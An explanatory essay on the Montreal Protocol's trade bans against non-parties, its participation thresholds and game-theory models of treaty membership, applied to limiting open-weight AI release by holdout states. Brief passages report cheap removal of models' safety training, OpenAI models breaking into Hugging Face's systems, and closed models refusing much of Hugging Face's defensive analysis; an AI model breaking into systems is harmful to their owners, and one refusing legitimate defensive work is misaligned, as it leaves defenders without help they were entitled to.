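# Montreal Protocol trade measures against non-parties as a model for AI holdouts

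## What problem do trade measures against non-parties address?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that commits states to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. CFCs were once widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the upper atmosphere, they destroy ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. According to the review *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries had phased out CFCs by 1995 and the whole world had by 2010, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

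Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol obliges the parties (the states that the treaty binds) to ban or limit trade in the chemicals it controls with non-parties (the states that it does not bind). Such a duty is called a non-party trade measure. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), credits the threat of lost trade with deterring states from staying out. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) applies the protocol's lessons to antimicrobial resistance, the spread of microbes that drugs no longer kill. The protocol may also be relevant to artificial intelligence. If governments agreed to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous AI models, a state outside the agreement could still let its own developers publish one, and the members would want some way to dissuade it.

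### Consent, free riding and leakage

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out this rule, known as *pacta tertiis* after a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. *Article 34*, a legal commentary on the provision, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and adds that it is not absolute. For instance, a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as customary international law. But custom develops from the general practice of states, so it is little help to negotiators facing one determined holdout.

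Barrett points out that no state has to negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty. A state that has ratified can give notice and leave, or break its promises, because no international police force will make it keep them. The treaty therefore has to make membership worth having.

Trade measures against non-parties address free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others provide without contributing to it. The ozone layer is open to free riding because it is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, and nobody can exclude a country that fails to help protect it. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues credit the protocol with preventing millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts, and people in a country that had gone on using CFCs would have shared in that protection.

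An example with invented numbers shows why a country might stay out. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting CFCs costs a country 4, and each country's cut gives every one of the ten a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6, and if none does, each has 0. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gets 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a country's own cut costs it 4 and returns it 1, so it is better off by 3 if it doesn't cut. If all ten reason this way, they end up at 0. This is a prisoners' dilemma, which Barrett thinks captures problems like ozone, though only crudely. Countries had stronger incentives to cut CFCs in reality than in this example. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the expected benefits of action exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential states had reason to act even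 alone.

Barrett distinguishes leakage from free riding. Leakage is the move of a restricted activity to places that don't restrict it. A free rider need not change what it does, but with leakage, a non-party's factories expand to serve the customers whom the parties' factories have stopped supplying. Suppose in the example that nine countries cut and the tenth country's producers offset two of the nine cuts. The benefit to each country falls from 9 to 7, and each party is left with 3 instead of 5. The non-party also gets 7, plus the profit on its new production, so it does better than by free riding alone if that profit exceeds 2.

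*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that the protocol's trade bans addressed leakage directly by stopping industries from relocating to a non-party while still selling into the parties' markets. Barrett argues that the prospect of leakage was also mainly what made the Montreal threat believable, a point that formal models of treaty membership develop. Trade sanctions normally hurt the countries that impose them, so an outsider may doubt that they will be imposed. But parties that expect their lost production to move to non-parties have their own reason to cut the trade.

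Economists call a treaty self-enforcing if each state prefers to join and keep it, given what the others do, even though no authority can compel it. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this idea to public health, examining when countries will keep a joint promise to vaccinate. A self-enforcing treaty is not necessarily a good one. Barrett describes treaties that every interested state joins because they require so little, so free riding takes the form of weak obligations rather than missing members.

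### What it means to publish a model

An AI model that writes text or computer code is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

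Developers choose how much of this to release. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer usually withholds the training data and much of the code, although people often call such models "open source".

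Hosted and published models differ most in what can be done after something goes wrong. A host can watch for misuse, repair a flaw for all users at once, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of a published model can do none of this reliably. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts a considerable barrier in front of casual users, but a motivated user can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also observed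 in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report on open models, that a developer cannot see what people do with a copy on their own machines.

Regulators have begun to treat model weights and access to hosted AI services differently. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, October 2026) describes draft Chinese rules that could require approval before the weights of some top models go abroad. The reported thresholds include 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten best models on relevant leaderboards. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and apps.

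### One holdout

No international agreement covers open-weight release. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can therefore freely publish the kind of model that another has judged too dangerous to release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing open-weight misuse a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

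Suppose most of the states with capable developers agreed to limit the release of certain models. An AI holdout would be a state outside that agreement, or a developer under its jurisdiction, that could release what the agreement restricts. A single release by the holdout could defeat the limit, since people in the member states could download the model too. According to NTIA, members trying to keep the model out would have to block foreign websites that carry the weights. There would also be a counterpart to leakage, because businesses that want a model they can run and adapt themselves would switch from the members' developers to the holdout's.

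The candidates for this role are well known. Hedlin (2026) says in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now available are Chinese, including Kimi K3. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

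Protecting the ozone layer and withholding AI models differ in how much they suffer from a missing contributor. *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett's book on global public goods, has separate chapters on goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states and goods that depend on the states that contribute the least. The ozone layer belongs with the first. If qᵢ is the effort of country i, protection depends on the sum q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ, so when a small country stays out, the others still get most of the benefit of their efforts. Eradicating polio is the usual example of the second kind, called a weakest-link good. It depends on the minimum of the qᵢ, because a single country where the virus persists can reinfect the rest. Non-release looks much more like polio. Let qᵢ be 1 if capable developer i holds back a given kind of model and 0 if it publishes. If one developer publishes, the minimum is zero,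 however many others hold back.

Real releases are less absolute than the formula implies. Only developers able to build such a model matter, which may be a handful, and a weaker or later release does less damage to the limit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the delay for an actor whom a developer refuses. The actor can get a substitute by several routes, including theft, purchase through intermediaries and a foreign release, and the delay ends when the first route succeeds. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of success per unit of time, their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total. The paper's baseline rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years. Adding one more foreign developer who would publish after six months on average (a rate of 2) raises the total to 2.95 and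 cuts the wait to about four months. The baseline is assumed rather than measured, but the arithmetic shows how one fast route can largely determine the wait when the others are slow.

The polio comparison also makes the AI problem look easier than it is, because a country that still has polio has its own reasons to eliminate it. A developer that publishes a powerful model may gain users and influence, while the harm from misuse falls largely on other people. An agreement on non-release would therefore be fragile in the way weakest-link goods are, and would also face the temptation to free ride that ozone negotiators faced.

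One company's rules already show how a release by one developer can loosen the restraint of another. In December 2026 IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, set out three levels that the developer DeepSeek had adopted for its own models:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier. Publication requires an analysis against safety red lines, strict mitigations, explicit approval and tests with the guardrails off.
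- L3: the model is at or beyond the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can demonstrate and record a sufficient margin of safety.

The line between L1 and L2 depends on what other developers have published. When a rival releases a stronger model, a DeepSeek model at L2 drops to L1 and the extra conditions no longer apply, even though the DeepSeek model has not changed.

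### Whether to limit release at all

People who accept everything above still disagree about whether governments should limit open-weight release. Supporters point to competition. Any company with servers can offer a published model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that rivalry among these hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that anyone can inspect an open model for flaws, and warns of a few closed providers holding too much power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that without open weights, poorer countries risk being excluded from AI's benefits because training a leading model from scratch is so expensive.

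The case for limits starts with how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that releasing a model with expert-level skill in virology would be irresponsible because it could let people without expertise engineer catastrophic biological weapons.

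Official and industry opinion has mostly leaned toward waiting before restricting open-weight models. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, though it wanted the government to build the capacity to monitor and act. In July 2026 an industry letter urged US policymakers to avoid premature limits. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to a Microsoft count reported in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter is weak evidence about risk because it comes from companies with a commercial stake.

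Much of the disagreement is about whom a limit would hold back. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a substitute, who may more often be poorly resourced defenders than spies or organised criminals. Brookings gives the example of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI models broke into in July 2026. The closed models that Hugging Face first tried refused much of the work of analysing the attack, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. But withholding a model also delays amateur criminals, who lack substitutes too and would gain nearly the full capability from a release. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Commey counts foreign releases among the substitutes, so the value of one country's limit depends partly on whether other countries keep to it.

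## What did the Montreal Protocol require of its parties?

Parties mainly had to reduce their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. The original 1987 treaty, reprinted in the UN Environment Programme Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), controlled eight substances, listed in its Annex A. Five were CFCs and three were halons, bromine compounds used to fight fires. Parties first had to freeze their annual CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then limit it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The 1987 text required only a freeze for halons. Developing countries that used little of these substances had ten more years to comply, and a Multilateral Fund later helped them pay.

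The protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports none and exports 90 consumes 10. Both the trade rules and the entry-into-force rule depend on this definition.

### Trade in the chemicals themselves

The first rule in Article 4 guarded against leakage by requiring each party to ban imports of the Annex A substances from any non-party. The ban applied from 1 January 1990, one year after the treaty took effect.

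The 1987 rules on exports were looser. Only the developing countries with the longer timetable had to stop exporting to non-parties, from 1 January 1993. Other parties could continue, but from the same date they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. When one party sells a tonne to another, the seller subtracts it and the buyer adds it, so it is counted once. Non-parties had no limits, so without this rule a tonne sold to one would not have counted against any country's limit.

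Suppose a party has a limit of 80 tonnes. It makes 100, uses 80 at home and sells 20 to a non-party. Under the ordinary formula its consumption is 100 − 20 = 80, so it complies. Under the 1993 rule it can't subtract the exports to the non-party, so its consumption is 100 and it has to cut 20 tonnes. Each tonne it sells to a non-party now leaves one tonne less for its own industry.

An amendment agreed in London in 1990 went further by requiring every party that accepted it to ban these exports outright, also from 1 January 1993. The wording now in force, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, keeps that date.

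The import ban hurt non-parties that made CFCs and wanted to sell them, while the export ban hurt non-parties that had no CFC plant and needed supplies to service their refrigerators and air conditioners. A country without a plant could still buy from other non-parties, but it lost a possible supplier each time one of them joined the Protocol.

To enforce either ban, governments need to know what is crossing their borders. The 1987 text required parties to report their exports each year, listing those to parties and those to non-parties separately. According to the World Trade Organization secretariat's chapter *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, parties must now also run a licensing system for imports and exports of the controlled chemicals.

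### Products, technology and subsidies

The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes any substance already inside a manufactured product. The import ban therefore covered a drum of CFC-12 but not a refrigerator containing it. Without further rules, a manufacturer in a non-party could have kept selling CFCs to the parties inside its appliances.

Article 4 separately required the parties to draw up a list of products containing the Annex A substances, and to ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*, an index of decisions, shows that the parties took up the list, known as Annex D, at their third and fourth meetings. Unlike the ban on the chemicals, the product ban did not bind parties that formally objected to the list.

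The most ambitious clause concerned products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts that factories cleaned with CFC solvents. A ban on such goods would have threatened a non-party's exports well beyond refrigerators and spray cans. Before imposing a ban, the parties had to decide whether it was feasible, and they had to do so within five years of the treaty taking effect.

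UNEP's report of the 1992 meeting records that the parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, to study the question. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, from a year later, states that a ban or restriction was not feasible "at this stage" and asks the panel to review the matter regularly.

The decision gives no reasons, but the difficulty of inspection was probably one. A customs laboratory can find the CFC in a refrigerator, but it may not be able to tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with a CFC solvent. The importing country would have to trust the manufacturer's paperwork or send inspectors to the factory. The widest of the Protocol's trade threats therefore never took effect. It may still have had some influence before 1993, since a government with a large electronics industry could not have known how the parties would decide.

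The rules on technology were weaker than the bans on chemicals. The 1987 text required each party only to "discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for producing and using controlled substances. The current version adds "to the fullest practicable extent", which is still not a ban. The rule on public money was firmer. Parties must not give new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports to non-parties of equipment, plants or technology that would help them make the chemicals. But a company that needed no government support could sell a CFC plant to a non-party without breaching Article 4 if its government had done something to discourage the sale, although the buyer would later have difficulty finding customers.

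These duties did not apply to technology that recovered, recycled or destroyed the chemicals, or that helped to develop substitutes, so parties could help a non-party give up CFCs.

### When a non-party could trade like a party

A non-party can avoid the trade bans without joining the treaty. Parties may trade with it if a meeting of the parties determines, based on data the country has submitted, that it fully complies with the treaty's control measures and with Article 4. The country therefore has to cut its own consumption and also refuse to trade with other non-parties, so that it doesn't become a channel for goods that the parties have banned.

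The 1987 version of this exemption covered only imports from the compliant country. The current version also covers exports to it, which matter more to a country that buys its chemicals abroad.

Colombia obtained the exemption in November 1992. It was not yet a party, but it had sent its data to the Secretariat and to the meeting, and the parties accepted that it was complying in full. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for it. Colombia therefore avoided an interruption in trade while it finished joining.

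The exemption makes the trade bans a conditional restriction, meaning a trade limit that is lifted when the target changes its conduct in a stated way. Here, the target must use and trade the chemicals as a party would. Governments usually show this by signing the treaty. A government that objected to the treaty for some unrelated reason could stay out and keep trading with the parties, but only if it made the cuts anyway.

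Joining still has a slight advantage over complying from outside. The parties decide collectively whether to grant the exemption, and a non-party has no vote. A compliant non-party meets the treaty's requirements but has less say over what they will be in the future.

### Being a non-party for one chemical

A country can belong to the Montreal Protocol and still count as a non-party for some of the chemicals it controls, because adding new chemicals has required amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them. The parties can also use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and this binds every party, including any that voted against it.

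Article 4 now defines "State not party to this Protocol" separately for each substance. A country that has not agreed to be bound by the controls on a substance is a non-party for that substance, whatever else it has ratified. This prevents a party from ignoring an amendment and still trading freely in the chemicals it covers.

Most of the countries affected by the rule seem to have been slow to ratify rather than opposed to the controls. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions applying the exemption to Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan in 2005, and to Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua in 2012. None of the eleven was a party to the Beijing Amendment of 1999. The exemption kept their late ratification from interrupting trade.

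Two articles of the 1987 text closed off other ways to join on easier terms. Article 18 forbids reservations, the statements by which a state accepts a treaty but excludes some of its provisions. Article 17 requires a country that joins late to meet immediately all the obligations that apply by then to the original parties, apart from the special terms for developing countries, so a country could not get a slower timetable by waiting.

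### How many countries had to join first

The treaty also contained a minimum participation clause, a rule that a treaty takes effect only when a stated number or share of states has joined. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16* sets the date of 1 January 1989, on two main conditions:

- At least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified.
- Those that had ratified accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986.

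The Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, also had to be in force. If any condition was unmet on 1 January 1989, the Protocol would take effect 90 days after the last one was met. A ratification by a regional organisation, such as the European Community, did not count in addition to those of its member states. Enough ratifications arrived in time for the Protocol to enter into force on schedule.

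The negotiators did not write their reasons for the consumption test into the clause, but an example shows its effect. If the treaty had required only eleven ratifications, eleven countries with 2% of world consumption between them could have brought it into force. Their required cuts would have done almost nothing for the ozone layer, and their import ban would have put little pressure on CFC producers outside the treaty, who would have lost access to only 2% of the world market. With two-thirds of consumption inside the treaty, an outside producer that had been selling evenly around the world would lose at least two-thirds of its sales.

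The same test protected countries that ratified early. A government could ratify in 1988 knowing that it would not have to start cutting, or restrict its trade, until most of the world's consumption was covered. This removed one reason for countries to wait for each other.

Consumption is also a better measure than production if the import ban is meant to hurt producers in non-parties, because the ban cuts them off from customers in the parties, and consumption measures how much those customers use. A country that made a great deal of CFC and exported nearly all of it would have counted little toward the threshold, and closing its home market would have cost foreign producers little.

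The consumption test gave a veto to any country or bloc with more than a third of 1986 consumption, because the treaty could not take effect without its ratification. Without the requirement of eleven ratifications, a few very large consumers could have met the two-thirds test and brought the treaty into force by themselves.

Some voting rules in the 1987 text gave more weight to countries that consumed large amounts of the controlled substances. If the parties could not reach consensus on a new adjustment, it needed two-thirds of the votes cast, from parties that together had at least half of the parties' total consumption. Dropping the planned 50% cut in CFCs required two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the consumption. These rules suggest that the negotiators wanted each important step to have the consent of the countries with the most to cut.

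### Adding more chemicals

Each amendment that added chemicals to the treaty eventually brought a ban on trading them with non-parties. The table gives the dates when the import and export bans took effect or had to be in place. For many of the chemicals, Article 4 gives parties a year from the amendment's entry into force to impose the bans.

| Amendment | In force | Chemicals added to the trade bans | Trade with non-parties banned |
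|---|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | August 1992 | Further CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | By August 1993 |
| Copenhagen (1992) | June 1994 | Hydrobromofluorocarbons | By June 1995 |
| Montreal (1997) | November 1999 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide | By November 2000 |
| Beijing (1999) | February 2002 | Bromochloromethane | By February 2003 |
| Beijing (1999) | February 2002 | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | From January 2004 |
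| Kigali (2016) | January 2019 | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | From January 2033 |

The trade bans sometimes came later than the limits on use. HCFCs, which industry adopted as less damaging substitutes for CFCs, were already controlled substances in 1993. That year, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/20*, the parties asked their expert panel to assess whether the trade measures could extend to HCFCs and methyl bromide, and what this would involve. The HCFC ban began more than ten years later, and the parties had to take separate decisions on its application in 2003 and 2008.

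By 2009 every state had ratified the Protocol, and by 2014 every party had ratified the first four amendments, so there were no non-parties left for the trade bans to apply to. According to the WTO chapter, the provisions became less relevant for a time, until the Kigali Amendment made them relevant again.

### The ban on HFCs

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to phase them down. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the tenth anniversary, developed countries must cut production and consumption by 85% from their baselines by 2036. Most developing countries must cut by 80% by 2045, while ten countries with very hot climates have until 2047 to cut by 85%.

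The Kigali Amendment has separate entry-into-force rules for its limits on HFCs and its bans on trading HFCs with non-parties, according to the text published by the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (*Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024). The limits needed twenty ratifications and could start on 1 January 2019. The trade bans needed seventy ratifications and cannot start before 1 January 2033. Both thresholds depend only on the number of ratifications, regardless of consumption, so in principle seventy countries with small HFC markets could have triggered the trade bans.

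Participation has far exceeded both thresholds. The amendment's entry in the United Nations Treaty Collection, *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal*, listed 163 parties and gave 1 January 2033 as the date the trade provisions will take effect.

Until 2033, Article 4 leaves parties to the Kigali Amendment free to trade HFCs with countries outside it. After that, those countries will count as non-parties for HFCs, even though they belong to the Montreal Protocol, and parties to the amendment will have to stop trading HFCs with them. A country that met the HFC limits without ratifying the amendment could ask to keep its trade under the exemption that Colombia used.

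In 2033, most developed countries will be limited to 30% of their baseline HFC consumption, and in 2034 to 20%. Most developing countries will still be allowed 90% of theirs until the end of 2034. Under the ban, a non-party that exports HFCs would therefore lose a shrinking market in developed countries and markets in developing countries that might still be large. A non-party that imports HFCs would lose its suppliers in every country that had ratified.

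In November 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. Five of the other 22 are in Africa: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. UNEP had hoped for universal ratification by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October. Ratifications are still rising, however. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) counted 169 a year earlier, and the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* lists Saudi Arabia and Pakistan among that year's new members.

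All 176 joined before any ban on trade in HFCs had taken effect, so they may have been responding to the prospect of losing that trade, but not to an actual loss. Refrigerators and air conditioners last for many years, so a government that expects its people to need HFCs to service them after 2032 has a reason to ratify well before the ban begins.

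## Why would a trade ban make a country join?

A country outside the Montreal Protocol avoided the cost of cutting its use of CFCs but lost trade with the parties. Each new party increased that loss, so each country's best choice depended on what the others did. Economists study such choices with simple games, and a game without trade shows how little a treaty can achieve when there is no penalty for staying out.

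### A treaty with no trade threat

Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to contribute to a public good such as the ozone layer. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe the payoffs with two numbers, α and β. A country that doesn't contribute gets α, plus β for each country that does. A contributor gives up α and gets β for each contributor, including itself.

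Suppose a country keeps α = 5 if it doesn't contribute, and each contribution gives every country β = 2. If no country contributes, each gets 5, and if all ten contribute, each gets 20. But as in the earlier prisoners' dilemma over CFCs, a country is always better off by 3 if it doesn't contribute, because contributing means giving up 5 to get back only 2.

If the countries can sign a treaty, each first decides separately whether to join, and the parties then decide together whether to contribute. They contribute only if this leaves each of them at least as well off as if nobody contributed. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) analyze a game of this kind in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*. They call a group of parties stable if none of them wants to leave and no other country wants to join. This test comes from a 1983 study of cartels, and economists including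 Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) applied it to environmental treaties.

With s parties contributing, each party gets 2s. Two parties would get 4 each, less than the 5 they would have with no contributions at all, so they wouldn't go ahead. Three would get 6 each, so they would. Three is also the only stable number:

- If one of three parties leaves, the other two stop contributing and the leaver's payoff falls from 6 to 5, so it stays.
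- A non-party gets 5 + (2 × 3) = 11. As a fourth party it would get 8, so it stays out.
- One of four parties gets 8. If it leaves, the other three carry on and it gets 11. Parties to any larger treaty have the same temptation to leave.

The three parties therefore get 6 each and the seven non-parties get 11 each. Every country would rather be one of the seven, and the model doesn't determine which three join. The ten payoffs add up to 95, compared with 50 without a treaty and 200 if all ten contributed. With 200 countries and the same α and β, there would still be only three parties.

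All ten could instead agree to stop contributing if anyone left. Each would then get 20 by staying and 5 by leaving. But if one country left, the other nine would get 18 each by carrying on and 5 by stopping, so the leaver could expect them to carry on. In 1999, Barrett objected that theories relying on such threats assume governments can't renegotiate. By then, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had renegotiated it several times.

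The threat can be more believable when it comes from a small group. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a locust-control agreement between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan. The agreement ends if fewer than three members remain, unless the last two decide to continue. Each member knows that if it doesn't control locusts, its neighbours have little reason to do so.

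The number three depends on the values chosen for α and β, because the stable number of parties is α/β (here 2.5) rounded up to a whole number. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found in a related model that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others. A large treaty can be stable without achieving much, however. If β were 0.55, the treaty would be worth having only with all ten countries. All ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5, getting 5.5 instead of 5.

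The Montreal Protocol has far more parties than this theory predicts, and it required large cuts. Osmani and Tol write that the basic model can't explain environmental treaties with such high membership. This may be because the dilemma was weaker than the model assumes. FAO cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the United States would gain $1,373 billion by making the cuts alone, at a cost of $21 billion. For such a country, β is larger than α, so it makes the cuts whatever the others do. But many countries had less to gain from their own cuts, and for them the threat to trade may have mattered more.

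### Adding trade to the game

In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, every country also trades with every other country, and each can impose a tariff (a tax on imports) on any partner. The country's payoff from each trading partner is one of four numbers, from best to worst:

- a, if it imposes a tariff and the partner does not
- b, if neither imposes a tariff
- c, if both do
- d, if only the partner does

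A country may gain from a tariff that its partner leaves unanswered, since foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep their customers.

Under the treaty, parties contribute to the public good, trade freely with each other and impose tariffs on non-parties. This makes it a linked game, in which the trade terms a country gets depend on whether it contributes. We first assume that non-parties trade freely among themselves and do not retaliate.

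If there are N countries and k others have joined, joining changes a country's payoff by

(b − d)k + (a − b)(N − 1 − k) − (α − β).

A country that joins avoids a tariff from each of the k parties, gaining b − d per party. It also gains a − b from its own tariff on each country still outside, but it loses α − β because it has to contribute.

As an illustration with invented numbers, keep the ten countries and the same α and β, and let a = 1.1, b = 1.0, c = 0.7 and d = 0.4. Escaping a tariff is then worth 0.6, imposing one is worth 0.1, and contributing costs 3. With four other parties, joining changes a country's payoff by 2.4 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.1. With five it is 3.0 + 0.4 − 3 = 0.4, so joining pays. Setting the expression to zero gives the exact point at which a country is indifferent:

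k = [(α − β) − (a − b)(N − 1)] / [(b − d) − (a − b)] = 2.1 / 0.5 = 4.2.

This is the tipping point, the number of other members above which joining is a country's better choice.

If all ten countries join, each gets 20 from the public good and 9 from free trade, or 29 in total. A country that left would keep its contribution of 5 and still get 18 from the other nine countries' contributions. But those nine would tax its exports, cutting its gains from trade to 3.6 and its total to 26.6, so it stays in.

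With no treaty, each country gets 5 plus 9 from free trade, or 14. A country that joined alone would get 11.9, so none wants to join first. The trade threat can therefore keep countries in a full treaty but can't start one. Barrett points out that providing the public good is still a prisoners' dilemma. The trade threat changes only the decision to join, because a country now wants to join if enough others do.

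Other numbers would give other games. The result depends on three amounts:

- what a country saves by not contributing, α − β, which is 3 in the illustration
- what the first country to join gains from its tariffs on all the others, (a − b)(N − 1), which is 0.9
- what the last country to join gains by escaping everyone else's tariffs, (b − d)(N − 1), which is 5.4

| Game | Saving from not contributing | Who joins | Example (other numbers as above) |
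|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | Larger than both trade gains | Nobody | α = 8 |
| Chicken | Smaller than the first joiner's gain, larger than the last joiner's | Some countries | a = 1.5 and d = 0.7: eight join |
| Coordination | Larger than the first joiner's gain, smaller than the last joiner's | Nobody or everybody | The illustration |
| Cooperation | Smaller than both trade gains | Everybody | α = 2.5 |

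The trade threat is too weak to matter in a prisoners' dilemma, but in a cooperation game it is strong enough that each country joins regardless of what the others do. In a game of chicken, countries join while there are few parties, because they can then tax many non-parties, but later countries stay out.

Real countries differ, and a threat that persuades most of them may not persuade one with unusually high costs of contributing. Suppose nine countries are as in the illustration, but the tenth would save 6 by not contributing. Avoiding the other nine countries' tariffs is worth only 5.4 to it, so it stays out. A payment of 1 would be enough to make it join. Split equally, that payment would cost each of the other nine about 0.11, and each would gain 2 from the extra contribution.

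The Montreal Protocol combined the threat of trade restrictions with payments through its Multilateral Fund. Barrett argues that the payments also made it fairer to threaten developing countries, because without them some might have faced sanctions for failing to protect something they had little interest in protecting. He doubts that payments alone can achieve much, because the rich countries then have to find a way to make each other pay.

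### How an entry threshold gets countries past the tipping point

Countries in the coordination game could stay at a payoff of 14 each, even though all would prefer 29. Each might be willing to join if it expected five others to join, but fear being one of the first.

A minimum participation clause can remove that fear. If the treaty takes effect only when six countries have ratified it, those that ratify earlier don't have to contribute or impose tariffs until then. The table compares a country's payoffs with and without this clause.

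| Others that have ratified | No clause: join | No clause: stay out | Clause: join | Clause: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 29.0 | 26.6 | 29.0 | 26.6 |

With the clause, a country never does worse by ratifying, and sometimes it does better. If it ratifies early and too few others follow, it loses nothing. If exactly five others have ratified, its own ratification brings the treaty into force and raises its payoff from 14 to 21.4. If more than five others have ratified, the threat of a trade ban makes joining worthwhile.

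The threshold must be high enough that the trade threat makes a country better off joining than staying out. If it were three, three ratifications would bring the treaty into force, and each party would get 15.7. A non-party would get 18.2 and could expect only 17.6 if it joined, so the treaty could stall at three parties. A threshold of ten would avoid this, but any one country could block the treaty by refusing to ratify. With a threshold of six, it would take five countries to block it.

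The trade threat is still necessary. Without it, once six parties were contributing, another country would get 17 by staying out and 14 by joining, so the other four would stay out even after the threshold of six was met.

In *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Barrett showed that a believable threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation. No country then restricts trade, because every country has joined and there is nobody left to sanction. In the illustration, all ten countries still get the full 9 from free trade.

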